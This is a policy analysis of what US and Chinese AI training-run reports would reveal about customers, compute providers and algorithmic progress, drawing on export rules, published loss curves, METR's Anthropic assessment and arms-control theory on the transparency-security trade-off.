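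If AI Frontiers is right that Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate and American ones have weak security, China would already know more about American schedules from such clues than the United States would know about Chinese ones. Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, but only after training ends. An exchange of start dates would therefore give Washington more new information than Beijing, though Beijing would gain more from the chip counts and run lengths of individual American runs.

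## What reports reveal about customers

A rival would learn little from the customer's name if the customer in the sample report is OpenAI and the site belongs to Microsoft, because the two companies have had a public partnership for years. But the name could be the most valuable entry on the form if the customer is an intelligence agency or a company that has never trained a large model before.

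### What a name exposes

A series of named reports shows how much a developer depends on each compute provider. If a developer carried out three runs like the sample in a year, two of them with the same provider, a rival could conclude that without this provider the developer would lose two-thirds of its large-scale training until it found other chips. If the developer later moved to another provider, the rival would need other evidence to tell whether the reason was a dispute, a better price or a shortage of chips.

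Customer names also show who is entering the field. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the sample run would cost $432 million. A carmaker or bank that spent that much would be seriously committed to AI, and a rival government could learn of it before the company had anything to sell.

A customer's name may reveal little without ownership records, because a reseller or a subsidiary may sign the contract. The January 2024 cloud proposal therefore called for identifying the customer's ultimate owner as well. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters article, describes an indirect link of this kind. According to business filings in Singapore, a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba financed Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. The financing doesn't prove that Alibaba used either company's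 chips, but most readers of a form that named only Speedmatrix would not think to ask whether it did.

### Working out a deleted name

If the provider deletes the customer's name from the sample report but leaves the chips, the duration and the site, a rival can still try to identify the customer. It can start with the short list of companies able to pay for such a run, such as the 15 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 estimate, though there are probably more now.

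Knowing the site shortens the list further. Suppose press reports and company filings show that four of the 15 rent there. The site has 130,000 chips, of which one tenant rents 110,000 and the other three share 20,000. None of those three could have run a job on 100,000 chips, so the rival can conclude that the run belongs to the largest tenant. In general, only one tenant can control more than half of a site's chips, so a run that uses more than half must belong to that tenant.

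Deleting the number of chips as well would not help here, because the rival knows that the run was large enough to report. To pass 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% utilization, a customer needs about 32,000 of these chips, more than the three small tenants have combined. The provider would also have to delete the site, which would bring the list back to 15.

Real sites can be harder to match to a customer. Google trains its own models and also supplies computing to Anthropic, so an unnamed run at a Google data center has at least two plausible customers. A start date could help identify the right one. If the run began in January 2027, Anthropic would be the more likely customer, because it has publicly said it plans to start pretraining that month.

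Some forms might replace each customer's name with a code. If a customer kept the same code from one report to the next, a rival that identified the customer behind one run would know which other runs were for that customer.

Anonymity would protect customers better for runs as small as DeepSeek-V3's, because many more organizations can afford them, but the main reporting thresholds exclude runs of that size. The runs that governments most want to hear about have the fewest possible customers.

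Deleting names would probably hide more in Chinese reports than in American ones, because outsiders have fewer records to check the Chinese reports against. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese data centers belonging to over 60 operators, and finds that the largest tenant leases about a fifth of national capacity but does not file the annual report that American regulators require of listed companies. Several of the largest landlords have never sold shares to the public. An American analyst who had a Chinese report without names could make a good first guess at them, but would often have no lease or company accounts to confirm it.

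The protection may also weaken over time. Daley argues that a state under monitoring must consider what a rival could infer from stored data with future tools as well as current ones. A deleted name might be safe in 2027 but easy to work out in 2029, if the landlord has since listed its shares and published its main tenants.

### Chinese developers in foreign data centers

Many of the customers that most interest Washington train models outside China, on rented chips they could not legally import. ChinaTalk's central estimate is that this rented computing makes up more than a third of China's total.

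Data-center staff call a common arrangement "train abroad, infer at home", according to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 on the growing risks of using computing in Southeast Asia. In this arrangement, Chinese developers train their models in foreign data centers, where the chips are better, and serve users from data centers in China. If the practice is widespread, reports filed in China would miss many of the largest Chinese training runs.

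The same article reports that data-center capacity under contract in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, rose from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a New York Times analysis of 85 large data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Companies with Chinese customers or part-Chinese ownership built at least 29 of them. These figures measure buildings and electricity, not how much of the computing goes to training.

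Journalists have uncovered some individual customers. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that Nscale, a British compute provider, had deeper ties to China than outsiders had understood. Its customers include TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and Tencent, which will use 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia. If each chip is about as fast as a B200, Tencent would need all 6,000 for about 195 days to pass 10^26 operations at 40% utilization. A threshold set at that level could therefore leave the whole arrangement unreported.

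A report that names the customer could also settle disputes about who trained a model and where. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high as the latest American systems. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and of using them remotely through a party in Thailand. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that remote use was legal at the time and that Kratsios did not name the Thai party. A provider's report listing the customer, site and dates would have confirmed or refuted the claim about Thailand, but not the claim that Moonshot obtained chips illegally.

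### What Washington can learn without a treaty

American cloud companies serve customers around the world and keep records of their identities. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) suggested that the Commerce Department collect figures every six months on how much computing American providers supply to each region. These figures would reveal trends among customers too small for individual reports. For instance, a sudden rise in small computing jobs from Chinese customers might mean that developers were splitting large runs to avoid a threshold.

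The Chinese government has no comparable view of American developers. Heim and colleagues list OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. These cloud providers are all American, and Meta mostly supplies its own computing power. China's cloud companies therefore can't report on these developers, though China could learn about them through a treaty, a leak or theft.

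The American advantage is still partly unrealized, because the government does not automatically get companies' records. The January 2024 proposal would have required companies to report many of them, but it never took effect. Chinese developers also rent much of their foreign computing from non-American companies such as Nscale. Washington has influence over those companies because their chips depend on American technology.

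For years the United States did not use that influence to control rentals. The Commerce Department concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The fund manager Stephen Wu described the result in China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026): "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it."

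That changed on November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know the data center will supply a significant amount of computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The rule treats several other countries the same way, and it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

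Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance. This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,840, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At 40% utilization, they would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers far smaller customers than a training-run report would. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, judges that it covers almost any AI data center.

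Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face restrictions on future chips. Operators and exporters must also investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. A license application would presumably have to identify the Chinese customer, so Washington could get much of a customer list without offering Beijing anything in return. It would not automatically get the dates or size of each training run.

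Congress may extend this power. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate chip rentals as well as the chips themselves. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has yet to consider it. In an example from Senator McCormick's office (2025), the department could require a license before a Chinese firm rented a cluster of restricted chips abroad.

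Strict limits could also reduce what Washington learns. Heim and Egan warned in 2023 that the United States would lose intelligence and leverage if it broadly banned renting computing power to China, because customers would turn to less regulated countries or to Chinese technology. The shift to Chinese technology now seems to be happening to some extent. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). If their training moves to China as well, no foreign provider will have a record of it.

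### Uses for a list of customers

An intelligence service could use the list of providers' customers to choose its targets. If a developer guarded its own offices and networks well, the service might find it easier to recruit someone at the data center or attack the provider's software. The list would also show which providers had several important customers, all of whom might be exposed by one successful break-in.

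If a list linked large training runs to providers, companies could use it for ordinary recruitment. Engineers who have kept 100,000 chips working on one job for 90 days have rare experience, and the list would show competitors where to look for them.

American officials could check customers' names against the Entity List, which restricts exports to particular foreign organizations. Outsiders can sometimes find breaches without such reports. AsiaOne describes procurement records showing that a university with deep ties to the Chinese military bought Nvidia's H200 chips in October 2026 despite being on an American export blacklist. If the university had rented the chips from a private company instead, there might have been no public record, but the provider would have had a customer's name to report.

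Knowing a provider's customers also lets a government pressure the provider. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it may put foreign companies on the Entity List if they help evade the November rule, and may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-center investment since 2021, told its data centers to comply before the rule took effect, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). If Beijing learned that an American developer depended on a supplier that needed the Chinese market, it could try similar pressure on that supplier.

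Such pressure has a drawback for the country that applies it. Egan (2025) notes in *Global Compute and National Security* that even close American allies have called for computing that does not depend on the United States. If providers left American suppliers for that reason, the US government would also no longer be able to obtain their customer records.

### Announced partners and hidden state customers

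The customer's name is unlikely to be the most damaging field in a report about a leading American developer. A rival government already knows about the main partnerships and can often guess who uses a large site. If it learned that OpenAI did the sample run at a Microsoft data center, the number of chips and the dates would probably affect its plans more than the name. The name would still show which developer those figures belong to, which matters if the site has several large tenants.

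Publicity offers much less protection when the commercial link is obscure, as it was with Nscale's Chinese contracts. It also doesn't help a government that rents computing for secret work, since the fact that the government is a customer may itself be secret. Daley notes that the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, and that monitoring could show which facilities support national-security work. A rival that learned of a large run for an intelligence agency could infer that the agency wanted its own model, and might start a similar program or investigate everyone who worked at the site.

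Whether the form exposed the agency would depend on who signed the contract. The form would name the agency if it rented the chips itself. If the agency paid a commercial developer to train the model, the form would name the developer, and only the purpose field might mention the agency. An American official reading a Chinese report would face the same problem. According to Faisal, Alibaba, which uses data centers in Southeast Asia, co-founded an AI laboratory that has links to the Chinese military and whose researchers have worked on automating cyberattacks. Alibaba's name on a report would not show whether a run was for that laboratory or for online shopping.

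Governments would probably exempt secret runs from any exchange, but the exemption itself could reveal that a secret run had taken place. A form with "withheld" in place of the customer's name would stand out if every other form had a name. Leaving out the whole report would be safer, unless satellite images showed the rival that the site's cooling fans had been turning for three months when the site reported no work. The rival might then suspect a secret customer, although the chips could just as well have been serving ordinary users.

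If reports left out customers' names, a government customer would be harder to identify at a busy commercial data center than at one built for a single agency. Anyone who knew what the agency's data center was for could work out who the customer was.

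## What reports reveal about algorithmic progress

A rival that knows how much compute two developers used and how well their models perform can judge whose methods are more efficient. Compute alone isn't enough, because both developers could use 3.1 × 10^26 operations, the estimate for the sample run, and produce models of very different quality. Performance is usually easier to find out, since anyone with an account can test a model that is on sale. American developers mostly keep their compute figures to themselves, and a training-run report would supply them.

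### Calculating an efficiency gain

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. It improves when researchers find better training data, a better model design or a better way to adjust the weights. To measure the improvement, an analyst compares two runs that produced equally good models:

*efficiency gain = compute of the earlier run ÷ compute of the later run*

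Pretraining loss is a common measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The tester gives the model the start of a sentence and looks up the probability it assigned to the actual next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of about 0.92, and a better model would have a lower one. Researchers also call this measure log-perplexity.

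Suppose the sample run starts in January and ends with a loss of 0.80. In July the same developer starts another 90-day run, with only 32,000 of the same chips, and reaches the same loss. The January run used 3.1 × 10^26 operations and the July run 1.0 × 10^26, so the developer has become 3.1 times as efficient in six months. To compare gains over different periods, an analyst converts them to a yearly rate:

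*yearly gain = (efficiency gain)^(12 ÷ months between the runs)*

In this example, algorithmic efficiency grows by 3.1 squared, or about 9.6-fold, a year. If the developer had used all 100,000 chips again in July, it could have trained a model that would have taken 9.6 × 10^26 operations with its January methods. A rival that counted only chips would have thought the developer had made no progress.

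Few pairs of runs end at exactly the same loss, so an analyst usually needs a correction:

*efficiency gain = (earlier compute ÷ later compute) × 10^(d ÷ s)*

In this formula, *d* is how much lower the later loss is, and *s* is how much the loss falls when a developer uses ten times the compute without changing its methods. If *s* is 0.08 and the July run reaches a loss of 0.78 instead of 0.80, the correction is 10^0.25, or about 1.8, and the gain over six months rises from 3.1 to 5.5. A rival would not know the developer's *s*, but could estimate it roughly by training its own models at several sizes.

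### What spoils the estimate

A rival that has only the chips and dates must assume a utilization. If it assumes 40% for both runs, it gets the 3.1-fold gain. If the developer actually achieved 30% in January and 50% in July, the true gain was 1.9-fold. If those figures were reversed, it was 5.2-fold. Converting the six-month gain to a yearly rate squares the error, so the yearly gain could be anywhere from about 3.5-fold to 27-fold. An error that affects both runs equally cancels out, so comparing two runs by one developer on the same chips is much more reliable than comparing an American developer with a Chinese one.

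Small errors in the loss also have a large effect on the estimate. With *s* at 0.08, an error of 0.01 in one of the two losses can move the estimated yearly gain from 9.6-fold down to 5.4-fold or up to 17-fold. A change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, can cause much larger errors. If a new tokenizer makes tokens 10% longer on average, an equally good model's loss per token rises by about 10%, because it has to predict more text at each step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o and may not have corrected its published losses for this.

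A training-run report can understate the compute needed to produce a model through distillation, in which a developer trains a model partly on text written by a stronger one. The report would omit the compute used to write that text, which counts as inference. It would also omit the stronger model's own training, which the rival could account for only if it had the report on that earlier run and knew that the two were linked. On the forum LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's Opus models may have improved quickly in 2026 partly because the company could distill from its larger Mythos models. A rival that mistook such an improvement for a general gain in efficiency would expect to match it with the same compute, and would fail without a stronger model to learn from.

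Reinforcement learning causes a different problem because it can greatly improve what a model can do while hardly changing its pretraining loss. In this later stage of training, the developer rewards the model for good answers, for instance in mathematics or programming. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026).

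Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress does not show up in the loss. The study measured the loss of the pretrained models underlying 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and compared these losses with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. A rival that tracked only loss would therefore have missed about half of the progress, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the closed models of the leading American companies.

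A rival could use capability scores instead of loss, but those also depend on how much computing the model uses when it answers. A reasoning model can score higher without further training by writing thousands of tokens of working before it replies. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures since reasoning models appeared in 2024. Within the same few months, developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computing at use time and written-out reasoning, so the effects of the three are hard to separate. If the July model in the example matched the January one on a mathematics test only because it was allowed ten times as many tokens, part of the 3.1-fold gain would come from computing that the developer had moved from training to use.

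These complications are fairly new. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that better models would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning instead. While that assumption held, an outsider could predict a model's abilities quite well from the size of its run. Now a rival would need to know how the developer divided its compute between the stages, and the sample report has no field for that.

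### OpenAI and Anthropic publish their losses

Two American developers have recently published such data, testing how much it gives away. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wanted developers to compare their losses and use them in shared safety standards. He acknowledged that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought that common safety measures were more urgent.

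OpenAI measured the losses on its own program code, which it keeps out of its training data. The table uses figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss back into a typical probability.

| Model or milestone | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
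| Model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

The speed of the recent decline in loss attracted more attention than the loss levels. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. According to a Swedish news article, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the ratio could be anywhere from four to ten, depending on how the lines are fitted. A slowdown would have been less surprising, because each further reduction in loss normally takes more compute than the last.

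OpenAI's chart shows when each model appeared but not how much compute it took. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training operations on the horizontal axis, and a rival that had the training-run reports could draw it. Even without the reports, the rival could make a rough start. In a conversation quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, OpenAI staff mention a convention that each whole version number stood for a 100-fold increase. By that convention, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was a tenfold increase. The loss fell by 0.08 over that step, which gives the value of *s* used above.

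At that value, a fall of 0.156 a year has the same effect as multiplying compute about 90-fold each year with unchanged methods. If reports showed that OpenAI's largest run had grown fivefold, the rival would attribute the remaining 18-fold to better methods. This estimate is crude because GPT-4 must have had better methods than GPT-3.5 as well as more compute, and the steep line is based on less than a year of models. Without a compute figure, though, the rival could not tell whether OpenAI had found better methods or just used more compute.

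The published levels are harder for a competitor to use than the trend. A Chinese developer can't test its models on OpenAI's private code, so it doesn't know whether its best model would score 0.76 or 0.90. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested on a small amount of data. Ord also objects that newer models train on more code and so do better on a test made of code. Ivanov's results count against that, at least for open-weight models, because measuring loss on web pages instead of code made little difference.

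The acceleration also doesn't appear in the broad capability indexes. Techkoll describes a possible reason from a METR research note of December 5. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra tokens when they answer. Capability indexes let models use many tokens, so scores can rise while the loss stays flat, as happened at OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. When the loss then starts to fall quickly, the indexes may show no matching acceleration. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its notes get less review than its full reports.

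On December 4 Anthropic published its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, describes this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a response in kind to OpenAI. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was nearly flat in earlier years, while Anthropic's kept falling. Nobody can compare the two companies' loss levels directly because they used different test data.

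Another LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information already explained most of the jump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the Spud model of March 2026 as the result of two years of research, and it was widely known that the company had failed to scale up pretraining during those years. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements at once, and then trained larger models on computing power it previously couldn't use well. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for this, since outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three to four months.

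gw offers this as the explanation to beat rather than an established fact, and it fits the flat years in OpenAI's curve well. If it is right, a rival would be wrong to expect another 90-fold improvement in 2027, because a backlog can be cleared only once. It would also mean that an attentive rival already knew that OpenAI had made a large advance, and roughly why. The loss data still added the size, which Brockman's remark had not given.

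### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

A month before it published its curve, Anthropic had withheld a lot of similar information. METR staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up AI development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists their sources, which were about 15 interviews with staff and internal data on test results, training compute, the number of employees and their use of AI.

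METR published its main conclusion, an estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the removals as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

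Anthropic had published a risk report in August and given METR a fuller private version, as METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains. Anthropic stated in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one indicator. Readers in August therefore had only an upper limit for the size of the speed-up. By November they had a number, but much of the explanation was still missing. dprkay notes that one Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation appears in METR's report as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

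Outsiders have tried to identify unnamed models in METR's chart. dprkay saw that two had the same dates as public models and inferred that each came from the same pretraining run as its public match. A third was probably a Mythos, judging by its timing and high score. If reports gave the dates of Anthropic's training runs, a rival could make such matches with much more confidence, and would then know each model's compute as well as its score.

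METR also wrote, in a passage dprkay quotes, that it was confident the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This gives a rival some of the information that training-run reports would, because it rules out the simplest explanation and leaves better methods as a likely one, though it doesn't identify those methods. A third LessWrong user, nostalgebraist, points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still active in November 2026, that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's doubled about a year later. That later change might therefore also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning rather than from the work of AI assistants. A competitor would need to respond differently to each explanation, and the published trend fits either.

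### Existence, size and method

By combining a training-run report with a test of the model, a rival can learn that a developer has become more efficient and roughly by how much. It can't learn the method behind the gain this way, and the method is what would let it cut its own costs directly.

Knowing only that a gain exists can change a laboratory's decision. Suppose a Chinese laboratory thinks it has a 20% chance of finding a threefold saving in compute. The search would cost $100 million and success would be worth $300 million, so the laboratory expects to lose $40 million and doesn't try. It then learns that an American developer has found such a saving, and raises its estimate of its own chance to 50%. It now expects to gain $50 million, so it goes ahead. The information is worth $50 million to the laboratory even though it doesn't reveal the technique.

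The size of a gain matters more for planning and bargaining. A government that knew of the 9.6-fold yearly gain in the example would realize that a cap of 10^26 operations agreed in January would, a year later, allow a model that had needed 9.6 × 10^26 operations when the cap was set. It could insist on a cap that fell over time. It might also consider waiting to buy chips, since at the same rent an equally good run would cost about $139 million in July instead of $432 million in January. Waiting would be a mistake if its own developers couldn't find the same methods.

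Even an exact figure would give a rival little idea where to look for those methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of each year's publicly known model designs and training data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient. A rival who saw only the combined figure could not have worked out how much came from each, and might have put money into the less productive kind of research.

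The split may also differ at the scale of a reported run. The experiments used at most 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than the main American threshold. Patel and Han think that careful data selection matters less for large models, and that better designs have helped mainly by letting developers use more chips without the training breaking down. A rival that calculated efficiency gains by comparing two runs of equal performance would miss that benefit. It might see the benefit more easily in the chip counts, if a developer that had never used more than 30,000 chips in one run then used 100,000.

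The two companies' behavior suggests that they worry most about revealing their methods. Both have published trends that show roughly how large their gains are, but neither has published the techniques behind them. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that METR's unredacted report already included Anthropic's losses, though he has no inside information. If he is right, Anthropic withheld the figures on November 5 and released them on December 4, after OpenAI had released its own. The release would be hard to explain if Anthropic thought the figures would greatly help competitors.

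In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argue more generally for openness, urging leading developers to voluntarily publish information about the science of AI progress. They argue that most or all leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand the industry-wide technical measures, so publishing them is unlikely to change the balance between the two countries. They also note that such openness used to be normal. OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail in 2020, and Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022.

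This argument is plausible for industry averages, but it is a judgment about what Chinese companies know, and Fist and colleagues say only "likely". It applies less well to training-run reports, which would describe single runs by named companies. A Chinese developer may know that efficiency across the industry improves several-fold a year without knowing that one American competitor has just improved much faster than the others.

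Such reports would also help American researchers more than Chinese ones to calculate algorithmic gains. American researchers can use Ivanov's method to measure the loss of open-weight Chinese models themselves, so a Chinese report would often supply the only number they lack. Chinese researchers can usually test the leading American models only through the companies' services. To calculate a gain from an American report, they would have to rely on whatever losses the companies chose to publish or on capability scores, which are complicated by reinforcement learning and computing at use time.

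Fist and colleagues make an exception for new breakthroughs, which they consider less suitable for publication, particularly when foreign companies can't yet match them. A report could expose such a breakthrough just by giving the size of a run. Suppose an American developer released a model as good as the best on the market, and its only recent report was for a run of 1.0 × 10^26 operations, while its competitors needed 10 × 10^26. A rival government would suspect a tenfold advance. If it could rule out distillation and unreported runs, it would know which company to study.

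## Why proof of compliance can give away too much

If two rival governments agreed to declare every large training run, each would want proof that the other was keeping its word. But the details that proved compliance would also be useful to a rival.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this problem the transparency-security trade-off and argue that it is the main obstacle to arms control. In their view, states refuse to let a rival's inspectors see enough to catch any cheating because the inspectors would also see things that would help the rival in a war or an arms race. Fear of cheating can't explain the lack of agreements by itself, they argue, because a state can always allow that much access.

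### The two conditions for a deal

In the model, state A monitors and state B might arm. They bargain over a dispute, and in each period A either makes an offer or starts a conflict, which could be an invasion, sanctions or an arms race. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to try to develop a new weapon in secret. Each attempt has a cost and some chance of success, and if B succeeds, A finds out.

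The symbol τ is the chance that A detects an attempt before it succeeds, and W is what a state can expect to get from a conflict:

- **τ(closed)** and **τ(open)**: A's chance of detection when it relies on its own satellites and spies, and when B cooperates
- **Wᴬ(closed)** and **Wᴬ(open)**: the value of conflict to A in each case
- **Wᴮ(closed)** and **Wᴮ(open)**: the value of conflict to B in each case

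Opening up improves detection, so τ(open) is at least as high as τ(closed). It may also give A useful military information, so Wᴬ(open) can be higher than Wᴬ(closed), and Wᴮ(open) lower than Wᴮ(closed). A deal that relies on B's openness must meet two conditions:

*transparency: τ(open) ≥ τ(min)*

*security: τ(open) ≤ τ(max)*

τ(min) is the lowest chance of detection at which B gains nothing by cheating. τ(max) is the most openness B can allow before A would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned. If τ(min) is higher than τ(max), no level of openness meets both conditions. The two states can then make a deal only if A's satellites and spies are good enough by themselves, so that τ(closed) reaches τ(min).

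If monitoring revealed only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. B could allow enough monitoring that A would almost certainly notice an attempt to cheat. A would then be at least as able to respond as it would be without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of arming.

### An example with training-run reports

Suppose B promises not to carry out undeclared training runs and files reports so that A can check that B keeps the promise. The numbers in this example are invented, and it leaves out the model's discount on later results.

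The dispute is worth 100 in total. In a conflict, A would get 60 and B 30, and the other 10 would be lost. A will therefore offer B at most 40 to keep the deal. A secret training program would cost B 1 and have a 20% chance of producing a model that raised B's value to 75. If the program failed, B would get 30 if A had caught it and 40 if not:

*B's expected result from cheating = −1 + 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × (40 − 10τ) = 46 − 8τ*

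Keeping the deal gives B 40, so cheating doesn't pay if τ is at least 75%.

B could also stop reporting and start the program openly. That would give it −1 + 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 30, or 38, so the deal must leave B at least 38 and A at most 62. If the reports raised A's value in a conflict above 62, A would do better to break the deal.

The table compares a data center that does only commercial work with one that also serves the military. When openness raises A's value in a conflict, it lowers B's by the same amount.

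| What B discloses | A's chance of detection | A's value in conflict, commercial site | A's value in conflict, shared site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 60 | 60 |
| Chips and duration | 60% | 60 | 61 |
| Chips, duration, customer and site | 85% | 61 | 66 |
| The same, plus inspectors on site | 95% | 64 | 75 |

At the commercial site, a deal is possible if B discloses all four fields of the sample report. A's value in a conflict is then 61, so A will offer B only 39. The detection needed rises slightly, to 78%, but the report provides 85%. Adding inspectors would improve detection but make the deal impossible, because it would raise A's value in a conflict above 62.

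No row works at the shared site. The first two make detection too unlikely, and the last two let A learn too much about B's military. The promise and the temptation to break it are the same in both cases, which differ only in what else A could learn at the site.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied how this problem varies across 24 weapons technologies. They looked at how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so states have been able to accept intensive inspections. The uses of drones, cyber weapons and space systems are also hard to tell apart, but these technologies are widely used, and states have reached almost no agreements on technologies of this kind.

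The same AI chips can serve shoppers or an army, and outsiders can't tell which. But a large training cluster is much easier to find than a cyber weapon. Daley therefore places AI computing somewhere between missiles in fixed silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, where a fermentation tank might hold beer, vaccine or a biological weapon.

### What rivals have managed to limit

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three periods whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and checking them would have required inspectors.

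Britain resisted inspections partly because the Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to protect it against Germany. A country with less computing power than its rivals believe might have a similar reason to refuse training-run reports.

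The United States and the Soviet Union also made agreements about what they could observe without inspections. In 1964 they failed to agree on a freeze on missiles and bombers that would have required inspections. Eight years later they signed SALT I, which limited missile launchers. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to spy satellites, which could count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so negotiators limited what satellites could count. Satellites were probably not the only reason, since a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States.

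Satellite images show the size of data centers fairly well but don't show training runs, so by the same logic, a limit on data center size would be easier to agree on than a limit on training runs. But it would also restrict ordinary commercial computing, so both countries might be unwilling to accept it.

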